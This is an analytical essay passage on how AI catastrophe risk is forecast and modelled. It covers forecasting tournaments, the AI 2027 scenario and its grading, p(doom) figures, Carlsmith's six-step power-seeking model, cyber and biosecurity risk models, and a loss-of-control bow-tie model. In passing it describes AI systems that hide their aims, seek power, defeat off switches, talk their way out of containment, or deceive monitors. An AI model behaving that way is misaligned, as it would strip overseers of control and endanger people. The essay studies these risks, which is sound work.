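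Readers soon supplied their own weights. In July 2001 Tom Wigley and Sarah Raper treated the panel's scenarios as equally likely and calculated a 90 per cent range of 1.7 to 4.9 °C for the warming from 1990 to 2100. Equal weights are not neutral, because they depend on how the panel divided up the future. Three of the six scenarios it chose as illustrations came from a single storyline. That storyline gets half the weight if each scenario counts equally and a quarter if each storyline does, much as a cause of car trouble seemed more important when the tree showed it as two branches. In 2020 Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters complained that researchers had widely presented a very high-emissions scenario from a later set as "business as usual", the kind of misreading Schneider had feared.

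Axios' *A new science of prediction* (2020) describes a compromise that keeps several scenarios but has forecasters put probabilities on particular events that can indicate which scenario is approaching. People can score those forecasts within a few years. The approach works only if the early events differ between scenarios, and a sudden catastrophe may have no early events to watch.

Granger Morgan and David Keith, who study energy and climate policy, criticised the storylines themselves in 2008. They argued that added detail makes a story seem more probable and makes other routes to the same emissions harder to imagine, so a few vivid storylines leave people overconfident. They drew on psychological research and on past energy forecasts, whose ranges had often been too narrow. They cited no test of people who had read the panel's scenarios. Tetlock's Canadian exercise supports their claim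 about detail. Schoemaker's students became less confident, but they worked with scenarios in an exercise, while most users of the climate scenarios are given a few finished stories.

Morgan and Keith suggested working backwards from an outcome, such as very high emissions, to find many different ways to reach it. Engineers draw fault trees in the same direction, but they would still have to judge, as the mechanics did, the probability of causes missing from the tree.

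## AI forecasts and AI scenarios that can already be checked

Some AI forecasters have put probabilities on particular events, and others have written storylines with dates, the same two approaches that divided the climate scientists. Nobody can check their estimates of catastrophe yet, but many of them also forecast test scores, revenues and inventions for the years up to 2026, and the outcomes of a good number of those forecasts are now known.

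### The 2022 tournament

The largest set of probabilities comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute held from June to October 2022. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports 169 participants. Some were experts in fields such as AI, nuclear war or pandemics, and the others were superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate forecasts. They worked through four stages of forecasting and debate. The organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

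Debate barely narrowed the gap between the two groups on AI, according to Longterm Wiki, an online reference work. The wiki gives the median estimate of the chance of human extinction caused by AI by 2100 as 0.38 per cent among superforecasters and 3 per cent among experts. Waiting will not show which group is right. If the risk were spread evenly over the 78 years, it would be about 1 in 20,000 a year by the superforecasters' estimate and 1 in 2,600 by the experts', and four years without extinction would have a probability above 99.8 per cent under either.

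The tournament's nearer questions are easier to score. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 had outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what AI went on to achieve:

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
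| Its score on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The four outcomes were not independent, because faster progress in AI raises all four scores at once. Each group therefore made something closer to one mistake than four, and the superforecasters' mistake was larger than the experts'. If the outcomes had been independent, their joint probability would have been about 1 in 32,000 on the superforecasters' figures and 1 in 500 on the experts'.

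Superforecasters and experts both overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured a small fraction of what either group expected, and the experts had expected more. The experts may have scored better on AI partly because they expected more of new technology in general, which would also explain why they did worse on climate technology. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

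Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The institute attributes this to the many questions about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of all the forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but there was no evidence that it beat extending the trend.

The institute found correlations close to zero between near-term accuracy and beliefs about long-term risks, so the accuracy scores give little reason to prefer 3 per cent to 0.38 per cent. It had hoped the scores would show whose long-term estimates to trust. A comparison using only AI questions would be more relevant, but there are too few so far. The next large batch can be checked in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then affirm that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters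 gave this a 1 per cent chance and experts 9 per cent.

### Outbreaks that AI might help to cause

The Forecasting Research Institute's later study, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, reports estimates of the chance of a smaller catastrophe, a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people in 2028. The participants were 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled forecasters. The median expert put the chance at 0.3 per cent, or 1.5 per cent if AI could match the best team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but the institute and its partner SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025.

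The low baseline depended on expecting AI to fall short. A forecaster's overall estimate should equal the average of the estimates with and without the condition, weighted by how likely the condition is. If q is the chance that AI passes the test in time, then

0.3 ≥ 1.5 × q, so q ≤ 20 per cent.

This rule need not apply exactly to group medians, but anyone who held these views should have moved their estimate towards 1.5 per cent after seeing the o3 result.

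A later survey suggests that forecasters did not raise their estimates after that result. Some months afterwards, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked a different panel of 77 people about the risk of a similar outbreak in 2028, as reported in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median estimate was again 0.3 per cent. Perhaps people discount a test once a machine has passed it, but they may also have had good reason to doubt that a written test measures the ability to make a virus.

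The survey accompanied a randomised trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks attempting the laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. In the group with only the internet, 6.6 per cent completed the three core tasks, compared with 5.2 per cent of those who also had AI models, or about five people and four if the groups were equal in size. Forecasters had expected 12 per cent without AI and 27 per cent with it. Superforecasters came closest, predicting 8 and 16 per cent, and virologists were furthest off, predicting 30 and 40 per cent. After seeing the results, the forecasters who answered again lowered their median estimate of the probability of an outbreak to 0.2 per cent.

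So forecasters underestimated AI on a written test but overestimated it in a laboratory. Causing an outbreak requires laboratory work as well as knowledge, and attackers would also have to get past any safeguards. The 46 experts' median forecast was 1.25 per cent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza, but it fell to 0.4 per cent if AI companies also protected their models against misuse and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

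### Eighteen months of forecasts

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared forecasts from several groups with events up to October 2026. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they promised within six months tended to take six to eighteen months.

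Todd expected AI to score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, which was more than most forecasters expected. AI reached 94 per cent by September. Superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic would together be earning $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the total passed $100 billion in July. The largest error was in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median estimate was that AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI's solution to one of the prize problems, the Navier–Stokes problem.

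Economic effects were an exception. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large change in GDP or employment by now, and there has been none.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), which collects the most prominent public predictions about AI, gives the opposite impression. Of the five predictions it had settled by August, one came true and four had named too early a date, including Elon Musk's forecast of an AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Bold predictions attract more attention, so this sample is a poor guide to what most forecasters thought. But Todd also chose which forecasts to score after seeing the outcomes, and some were his own. The 2022 tournament is a better sample because its organisers fixed the questions in advance, and its results on AI point the same way as Todd's.

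### What 2026 looks like

Daniel Kokotajlo, then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, published the scenario *What 2026 looks like* in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT's release. He wrote a hypothetical history of 2022, then one of 2023 that assumed the first was true, and continued this way to 2026. This is like following a single path through an event tree, and he expected the real world to leave that path quickly.

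In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Clara Collier (2026) reviewed the predictions with the forecaster who made them. Collier, who describes herself as instinctively a "sensible moderate", found them frighteningly accurate. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* lists some of the dates he got wrong.

| In the scenario | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Models write notes to themselves, and by 2025 the fashion is to run them longer before they answer | The same | Right, and on time |
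| AI assistants become useful in 2026 without speeding up world economic growth | The same | Right, and on time |
| The US is restricting chip exports to China by 2024 | Restrictions began in late 2022 | Right direction, too late |
| New factories ease the chip shortage in 2024 | The shortage grew worse | Wrong |
| AI learns to act on its own by playing games, after mastering Diplomacy in 2025 | AI played Diplomacy well in 2022, and companies trained agents on coding, mathematics and web research instead | Right result, wrong route |
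| Propaganda made with AI splits the internet into four separate territories by 2026 | It did not | Wrong |

Kokotajlo was most accurate about the order in which AI would gain abilities, from predicting text to chatting, then reasoning in writing, then acting as an agent. He says he kept asking what the obvious next step would be for existing technology, and that he was lucky to get the years nearly right. The scenario was less accurate on incidental details, such as its wrong mention of "Harris' election" in 2024.

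The failed prediction about propaganda matters more than the others because propaganda was the main harm in the story. Kokotajlo thinks he was probably wrong about it, though he points out that people who run networks of fake accounts do not publish their results. He predicted AI's capabilities much more accurately than how governments, parties and companies would use them, and estimating the chance of a catastrophe requires knowing both.

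He also challenged critics to produce a 2021 scenario of their own that was equally detailed and more accurate. This is a fair demand, since a vague forecast is less likely to be proved wrong. But Kokotajlo's scenario, like Shell's, would not have become famous if it had failed. His next scenario is a better test because many people read it before anyone could tell whether it would come true.

### AI 2027

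Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025, after about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. In it, an invented company, OpenBrain, uses AI to automate its programming and then its research, and reaches superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, during 2027. The scenario has two endings, one in which the race continues and one in which it slows down. Kokotajlo and colleagues later explained that 2027 was their single most likely year, and that their median dates were somewhat later.

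Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote *AI 2027*, published the first grades of its predictions in February in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. The table also includes Todd's comparison for September 2026.

| Measure | In the scenario | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing software, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| A leading AI company is worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
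| Leading company's yearly revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company's yearly revenue, September 2026 | $38 billion | about $65 billion |
| Leading company's head start over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

*AI 2027* was right about the general direction. As in the scenario, AI agents in 2025 were impressive but unreliable, few people used the general-purpose ones, and coding agents spread quickly. But Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that the numerical measures had moved at about 65 per cent of the predicted speed. They averaged by category because seven of the fifteen predictions concerned computing power, according to a footnote in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. Counting every prediction equally would have given 75 per cent.

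The grade translates into a delay. The scenario's rapid advance to superintelligence begins 21 months after publication and ends after 33. At 65 per cent of the speed, those become

21 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 32 months and 33 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 51 months,

or late 2027 to mid-2029. The method assumes that progress later in the story slips by the same proportion as progress in its first nine months, which covered the easiest part to predict.

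The grade has since risen. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, put the pace at 70 to 90 per cent in August. In November METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), mostly because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that this puts the acceleration due to AI five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their forecasting model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of so large an acceleration by November. If METR's central estimate is right, the scenario predicted the speed-up better than the model did. Their forecasts have also been unstable. Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's programmers moved from late 2029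 to mid-2028 in the spring, and to November 2027 in August.

Naam (2026), an outside critic, reads the evidence very differently in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. The paper looks at the length of task that AI can complete with 80 per cent reliability, measured by the time a person would need. Estimates based on benchmarks gave nearly 27 hours for the best models in September, but OpenAI's data on research work inside the company implied about 12 minutes. Measured against the OpenAI data, the figures in *AI 2027* were about 111 times too high. Naam thinks benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark, a criticism that also applies to much of Todd's scoring.

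Naam acknowledges the objection that some real tasks are impossible. If 15 per cent of requests are impossible for anyone, AI must complete 94 per cent of the rest to reach 80 per cent overall (0.80 ÷ 0.85). If more than 20 per cent are impossible, no AI can reach 80 per cent. The gap is therefore probably smaller than a factor of a hundred, but OpenAI's measure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the scenario implied. METR's finding could still hold if AI can do only short tasks, since a company can speed up its research by giving AI thousands of them. Anthropic required METR to remove the most compelling evidence from its report, according to Naam, so outsiders cannot resolve the conflict.

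Other statements are too vague to grade. A passage about late 2026, which the blog *MyNotes* (2025) reproduces, describes the job market for junior software engineers as "in turmoil". SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford University, reports that unemployment among new graduates reached 5.6 per cent in early 2026, up 1.6 percentage points in three years. It also cites research showing a notable fall in employment among young workers in jobs exposed to AI, such as software development. The direction is right, but there is no agreed level of unemployment that counts as turmoil.

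Government scenarios for AI offer even less to grade, because officials wrote them to test policies rather than to make forecasts. Britain's Government Office for Science prepared five scenarios for AI in 2030 around the time of the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. They ranged from highly capable systems that escape control to a future in which AI disappoints. Like Shell's planners, the officials attached no probabilities to their scenarios.

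### From capabilities to catastrophe

In its simplest form, an estimate of AI catastrophe multiplies two probabilities:

P(catastrophe) = P(AI becomes capable enough) × P(catastrophe, given such AI).

Estimates with more stages have the same structure. The scores so far mostly concern the first factor, the chance that sufficiently capable AI arrives. Suppose someone in 2022 gave a 20 per cent chance to its arrival this century and a 2 per cent chance to extinction if it arrived, for a total of 0.4 per cent. Even if recent progress made its arrival certain, the total would rise only to 2 per cent, still below the experts' median. Faster progress might also raise the chance of extinction if it arrived, by leaving less time for safety research, but a benchmark score cannot show by how much.

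Events have therefore refuted people who dismissed the danger because they thought powerful AI was a century away, but are much weaker evidence against people who thought such AI would be kept under control. A commenter on the grading of *AI 2027* noted that its claims about whether models share their makers' goals can't be graded until something goes wrong. Collier asked Kokotajlo how much the success of his first scenario should increase her belief in the second, and he answered, "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either." The second scenario involves more technological changes, including some with no precedent, and Kokotajlo agrees that each layer of speculation makes the whole story less likely. Readers easily forget this because of the conjunction error.

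### Personal estimates of doom

Many researchers and executives give a single overall probability of AI catastrophe, often called "p(doom)". Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* and *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* collect some of these estimates.

| Person | Estimate | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic | over 10% | human extinction within ten years |
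| Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel-winning AI researcher | 10 to 20% | human extinction caused by AI, no date given |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 25% | things going "really, really badly" |
| Elon Musk | about 20% | "p(doom)", not defined |
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | 99.99% | "p(doom)", not defined |

The numbers are hard to compare because they cover different periods and because "doom" means extinction to some people and the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control to others. Hubinger's 10 per cent in a decade, if spread evenly, is about 1 per cent a year, which is about 27 times the yearly rate implied by the tournament's experts and over 200 times the rate implied by the superforecasters.

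Hinton told CNN that anyone who gives such a figure is "really just making a wild guess", and nothing in the forecasting record contradicts him. Readers may still mistake the figure for a calculation, as some of the experts the AEC polled in 1957 feared. Axios observes that 10 per cent can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty inside a laboratory, while the public hears it as a safety warning, like one about an aeroplane.

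Stating the guesses is still worthwhile. As the swine flu decision of 1976 showed, people who refuse to give a number still make a judgement, and their disagreements become harder to find. A rough figure is also enough for some decisions. The superforecasters' median, the lowest estimate here, works out at about 1 in 20,000 a year, the same rate the Reactor Safety Study calculated for a core melt at a single reactor. An extinction risk of that size would deserve serious attention even if the true figure were several times lower.

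A single percentage doesn't account for what people do about the danger, which was the strongest objection to putting probabilities on climate scenarios. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who recently joined OpenAI's board, avoids this problem by making his forecast conditional. He expects people to lose control permanently if they build superintelligence without more robust methods of aligning it with human aims. But *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists conditional questions among the kinds where nobody yet knows how well the best forecasters perform, and those forecasters now include AI systems.

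## Probabilistic models of AI catastrophe

A single "p(doom)" figure doesn't show critics the reasoning behind it. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, split the danger into six steps and gave a probability for each in a 2021 report on whether power-seeking AI is an existential risk. Other researchers have since used more elaborate methods from reactor engineering.

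### Carlsmith's six steps

Carlsmith estimated the chance that, by 2070, AI systems with aims their makers did not intend would permanently take power from humanity. He considered AI that outperforms the best humans at important tasks such as science or hacking, and that can make plans and understand its situation. He estimated a probability for each step leading to that outcome, assuming that all the earlier steps had happened.

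| Step | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Such AI becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and use it | 80% | 52% |
| AI that never seeks power in unintended ways is much harder to build than AI that does but still looks attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
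| This grows until humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

All six figures are Carlsmith's own judgements, and in 2022 he raised the total to more than 10 per cent. The two 40 per cent figures concern how hard it is to align AI with human aims and whether a failure would grow out of control, and nobody has a record from which to estimate either. Raising both to 57 per cent would double the original total. Setting both at 80 per cent would give a total of 21 per cent, and setting both at 10 per cent would give 0.3 per cent. Even if recent progress made the first step certain, the original total would rise only to 7.9 per cent. Reviewers who estimated the same six steps reached totals ranging from a tiny fraction of 1 per cent to more than 75 per cent.

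### Too many stages, too few paths

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls one common error the "multiple-stage fallacy", and his colleague Nate Soares raised it against Carlsmith. Someone reluctant to give extreme figures might assign 80 per cent to each step of a five-step argument, for a combined probability of 33 per cent. If they split each step in two and assign 80 per cent to all ten, the combined probability falls to 11 per cent, although nothing about the world has changed. Each half-step would need about 89 per cent to keep the combined probability the same.

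People also find it hard to estimate the probability of a later step as if the earlier ones had happened. If AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage while seeking power, safety measures have failed badly, and the probability of the next step should reflect that. The product of these probabilities also covers only one path to catastrophe, and leaves out others such as people using obedient AI to seize power or make a biological weapon.

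Multiplying the probabilities is correct if each one is conditional on the steps before it, as Carlsmith's are meant to be. If the model leaves out other paths to catastrophe, it can be extended to include them. For example, if three other paths each had a 2 per cent chance, and no two of the four could happen together, adding them to Carlsmith's 5 per cent would give a total of 11 per cent. Judging the whole story at once, instead of step by step, can also lead people to rate a detailed story as more likely than one of its parts, which is known as the conjunction error. Carlsmith's 5 per cent is best read as an estimate for one path, and therefore as a low estimate for AI catastrophe as a whole.

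### Listing hazards by what the system can do

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, try to make assessors less likely to miss paths to harm. In their framework, PRA for AI, an assessor starts from a list of the system's "aspects" rather than from familiar disaster stories. These aspects cover what the system can do, what it knows, what it can reach or operate, and which areas of life it could affect. For each aspect, the assessor asks what harm could follow if the system is good at something and what could follow if it is bad at it.

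The assessor then traces pathways in both directions. For example, a hypothetical AI system might write software and have access to an electricity company's network. The assessor works forwards by asking what the system might do with that access, and backwards from a week-long blackout by asking which abilities and permissions would be needed to cause it. The backward search can reveal abilities that look harmless separately but could cause a blackout in combination. Event trees similarly work forwards from an initial event, while fault trees work backwards from a failure.

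Finally, the assessor places each scenario in a band for likelihood and a band for severity, because there are no failure records to support a precise figure. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, quote the formula the framework suggests for likelihood:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misused, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused).

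Probability ranges show uncertainty better than precise figures, but they widen quickly when multiplied. If the three factors lie between 10 and 100 per cent, 1 and 10 per cent, and 0.1 and 1 per cent, their product lies between one in a million and one in a thousand. That range may be narrow enough to rank dangers, but it is too wide to show that a system meets a limit of one in 10,000.

Wisakanto and her co-authors acknowledge that an AI system, unlike a pump, might search for new ways to fail. They compare assessing one to assessing a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running. A systematic list of aspects does not ensure that every failure is found, and it can be too long to use, as Murray and colleagues object.

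### SaferAI's nine cyber attacks

Murray's team at SaferAI, a research organisation, prefers to choose a few representative scenarios and estimate every step of each. The analysts first select combinations of attacker, target and method, then break each attack into factors they can estimate. They estimate those factors for attackers without AI, using reports on known attacks and expert review. Next they pick an indicator of AI's ability, such as its score on a hacking test, and ask experts how each factor would change if attackers had AI with a given score. A computer then draws values repeatedly from the experts' ranges and combines them:

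expected damage per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × P(success) × damage per success.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine attacks, from invoice fraud by an amateur to sabotage of an electricity grid by a state. In one, a criminal gang breaks into a small company, steals and encrypts its files and demands a ransom. In the baseline, the gang has a 60 per cent chance of getting in, a 50 per cent chance of then running its software, a 70 per cent chance of gaining wider privileges, and so on through ten uncertain steps.

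Multiplying the most likely values gives a 1.9 per cent chance of success. The chance would be 0.02 per cent with every step at the bottom of its range and 21 per cent with every step at the top. These extremes are improbable if the errors are unrelated, but much less improbable if one unknown, such as how well small companies maintain their defences, affects most of the steps.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the models estimated higher expected damage with the best AI of October 2025 than without AI. The damage rose most, proportionally, for email fraud by amateurs. It fell in the other two scenarios, espionage by a state and ransomware against large companies, though this may be partly an artefact. Human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one scenario, the ransomware attack on a small company. For the other eight, SaferAI asked a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as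 five invented experts.

The simulated experts sometimes gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline. Such ranges can lower the estimated damage by cutting rare high values out of the average, as in the Kansas laboratory assessment, even if the simulated experts' answers don't imply that AI has made attackers less effective.

SaferAI could compare human and simulated experts in the small-company scenario. Their probability estimates differed by only 6 per cent on average, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70 per cent lower. The increase in total risk could be more than ten times as large when calculated from the human experts' estimates. The totals for the other eight scenarios, which relied on simulated experts, may therefore be too low.

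The human estimates came from only nine of the 43 specialists SaferAI approached. One of the nine gave a figure with AI that was a third of the baseline, apparently because they had overlooked the baseline. The models hold defences constant and assume that attackers can get round AI companies' safeguards. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

Modellers could instead describe the AI to experts and ask them to estimate the total damage directly. Their estimates can allow for criminals rushing into a profitable kind of attack, or for companies spending more on security as losses mount, both of which a fixed multiplication leaves out. SaferAI's staff reply that experts find narrow questions easier and that a broad question leads each expert to imagine a different attack. But experts who agree on every step and still disagree about the total must disagree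 about how to combine the steps, which the modellers have already decided for them.

*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a study from the research group GovAI, broke the risk into attackers' ability, their willingness and the damage, and also asked specialists and successful forecasters to estimate the probability of an attack directly. Their median probability of at least one worm attack in 2026 costing $10 billion or more roughly tripled when they assumed that AI let a quarter of moderately skilled attackers produce elite hacking tools. This increase is a judgement about a hypothetical AI and does not show that such an attack became three times as likely.

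### Bayesian networks and thresholds

AI companies' safety frameworks mostly name a capability that would trigger precautions. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) propose in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* to set limits on the probability of harm instead, and to calculate that probability with a Bayesian network. Each node in the network represents an uncertain quantity, and arrows run from each node to the nodes it influences. When analysts learn the state of one node, they use Bayes' theorem to update the probabilities of the others.

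Suppose a regulator wants to keep the chance of more than $10 billion of damage from AI-assisted attacks next year below 15 per cent. An invented network has three nodes: whether AI can carry out a whole break-in unaided, whether it passes a hacking test, and whether damage exceeds $10 billion. Analysts think there is a 20 per cent chance that AI has the ability. They put the chance of such damage at 30 per cent if it does and 5 per cent if it does not, which makes

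0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 10 per cent.

AI with the ability passes the test 90 per cent of the time, and AI without it passes 20 per cent of the time. After a pass, the chance that the ability is real rises to

0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.2) ≈ 53 per cent,

and the chance of the damage rises to 18 per cent, which is over the limit. But if AI without the ability passes half the time, perhaps because its training included similar tasks, the result is 13 per cent and the regulator does nothing. The decision depends on a figure that few test designers have measured.

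Larger networks need many such figures, since a node with ten yes-or-no influences requires 1,024 probabilities, one for each combination. The arrows cannot form a loop, so a standard network cannot represent attackers and defenders responding to each other unless analysts add time steps. Jackson's team favours small networks for narrow questions. It does not propose a risk threshold, because it thinks society should decide how much risk is tolerable. The team suggests testing whether a network given only earlier evidence would have predicted real attacks. One candidate for this test is a Chinese state-sponsored campaign reported in November 2025, in which AI carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work.

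### A 12.8 per cent chance of losing control

In June 2026 a preprint put the probability that humans lose control of advanced AI by 2070 at 12.8 per cent, with a 90 per cent interval from 11.3 to 14.4 per cent. The modellers used a "bow tie", a fault tree leading into one central event and an event tree leading out of it. The fault tree has six threats, each with two or three barriers that might stop it. Multiplying each threat's probability by the chance that all its barriers fail, using the central inputs, gives:

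| Threat | Probability | All barriers fail | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI rapidly improves itself | 15% | 10.8% | 1.6% |
| AI seeks power and resources | 18% | 11.0% | 2.0% |
| AI hides its real aims | 20% | 13.5% | 2.7% |
| AI's aims become impossible to correct | 12% | 12.4% | 1.5% |
| AI defeats its off switch | 14% | 15.6% | 2.2% |
| People turn AI into a weapon | 10% | 24.8% | 2.5% |
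| Total | | | 12.4% |

The published figure is slightly higher because some of the input ranges are lopsided.

Almost none of the inputs are measurements. The modellers took them from books, surveys and reports, and acknowledge in many of their notes that no source states the figure and that they inferred it. For example, they assume that sealing an AI off from the outside world fails 50 to 70 per cent of the time. They base this partly on informal games in which one person played an AI and tried to talk another into releasing it.

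The model is also partly circular. Its inputs draw on Carlsmith's 40 per cent estimate for the difficulty of alignment and on the philosopher Toby Ord's one-in-ten chance of catastrophe from unaligned AI. The modellers then cite Carlsmith's and Ord's overall risk estimates as evidence that their result agrees with expert opinion.

The interval is narrow because the model treats the inputs as independent. When it draws dozens of values independently, high ones tend to cancel low ones. The model gives 4 per cent with every threat and barrier at the favourable end of its range, and 30 per cent with every one at the unfavourable end. The inputs could easily err in the same direction, since most depend on how hard advanced AI is to control.

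Barriers can also fail from a common cause. An AI that can deceive its makers, for example, might defeat safety training, monitoring and alignment methods together. If the barriers against each threat failed together as often as their individual failure rates allow, the total would be 38 per cent. The modellers also add the threats' probabilities as though no two threats could occur together, and correcting that would lower the total. Because these corrections work in opposite directions, 12.8 per cent is neither an upper nor a lower limit.

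The event tree has a plainer fault in how it scores severity. The modellers report an expected severity of 1.85 on a scale from 1 to 10 "conditional on the top event", which is losing control, and conclude that safeguards would limit the harm in most cases. But their stated formula includes the roughly one-in-eight chance of losing control, so the score is not conditional on it. Without that factor, their central inputs give a score of about 14, which exceeds the scale because the calculation adds the severities of six overlapping outcomes. The low score is therefore not evidence that losing control would be mild.

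### Where the numbers come from

These models rest on far less operating experience than a reactor PRA does, and some rest on none.

| Model | Data | Elicited judgement | Modeller's assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | none used directly | none beyond his own | all six probabilities, and the choice of a single path |
| PRA for AI | test results and incidents, where they exist | the likelihood and severity bands | the list of aspects and the formula |
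| SaferAI's cyber models | part of the baseline, such as past attacks and losses | AI's effect in one scenario | fixed defences, and simulated experts in place of people in eight scenarios |
| Bayesian networks | incidents and test scores, where they exist | most links between nodes | which nodes to include and which influence which |
| Loss-of-control model | almost none | published opinions, used indirectly | most barrier failure rates, and their independence |

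SaferAI's simulated experts belong in the last column because using them assumes that a language model's answers resemble what specialists would say. A test score is data about an AI system, but estimating the number of successful attacks from it still requires judgement.

### What 22 experts left unsolved

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, September 2026) reports on a workshop of 22 experts. Some of the people who developed PRA for AI, SaferAI's method and the Bayesian-network proposal co-wrote the paper, so its account of the weaknesses comes partly from within the field.

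Validation is the hardest problem, because models of AI catastrophe are meant to help prevent the events that would test them. Even ordinary cyber attacks are poorly recorded, and reports often omit whether the attacker used AI. As more attackers use AI, it will become harder to estimate what they could do without it.

Analysts can still check parts of a model. They can vary an input to see whether the conclusion changes, or run a randomised trial of one step. The trial in which novices attempted laboratory work with AI tested one part of a biological attack. A trial can correct the estimate for one step, but it cannot show that the model includes the right steps.

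Dependence between steps is hard to model because the number of pairs that might be related grows quickly, from ten with five factors to 45 with ten. Most current models assume independence, although an AI that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. Estimating every relationship would require more judgements from experts who already struggle with the basic ones, and those judgements could add more uncertainty than they remove. The workshop paper gives this as a practical reason to keep models small.

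However, small models cover less. SaferAI chose nine scenarios for cyber attacks alone, which have an established catalogue of methods. Loss of control has no equivalent catalogue, and there is no agreed test for whether a set of scenarios is large enough. Jackson and colleagues suggest that many current methods in effect give lower bounds on risk. A lower bound can show that a danger deserves attention, but not that a system is safe.

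They recommend building several models with different structures and comparing them. If all the models rank the same precaution first, a decision-maker can act on that even when their overall risk estimates differ. This only helps if the models are independent enough to have different errors, but several of those described here rely on the same small group of specialists and the same few published guesses. Using language models as experts adds another circularity, because they are the same kind of system as the one being assessed.

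### What Europe's code asks for

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, sets out how developers of the most advanced models can meet their duties under the AI Act. Signing is voluntary, but signatories agree to build scenarios for each "systemic" risk, model how the harm could come about, and estimate its probability and severity. The risks include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyber attacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

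The code calls for "state of the art" modelling but, as Jackson and colleagues point out, does not specify what qualifies, and researchers in the field have not agreed on this. The code allows qualitative estimates, so a developer can comply without calculating a probability.

Most of what developers have published concerns capabilities. Jackson and colleagues compared the companies' frameworks in January 2026 and found a few numbers. Magic, which develops AI for programming, set a threshold at a tenfold fall in the cost of certain attacks for an expert, and xAI defined a catastrophe as more than 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage. OpenAI once proposed treating a model as high-risk if it more than doubled an attacker's productivity, but later dropped the figure. These numbers describe an ability or an amount of harm, not the probability that the harm will happen. In September, the workshop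 paper still described the companies' thresholds as largely qualitative or capability-based.

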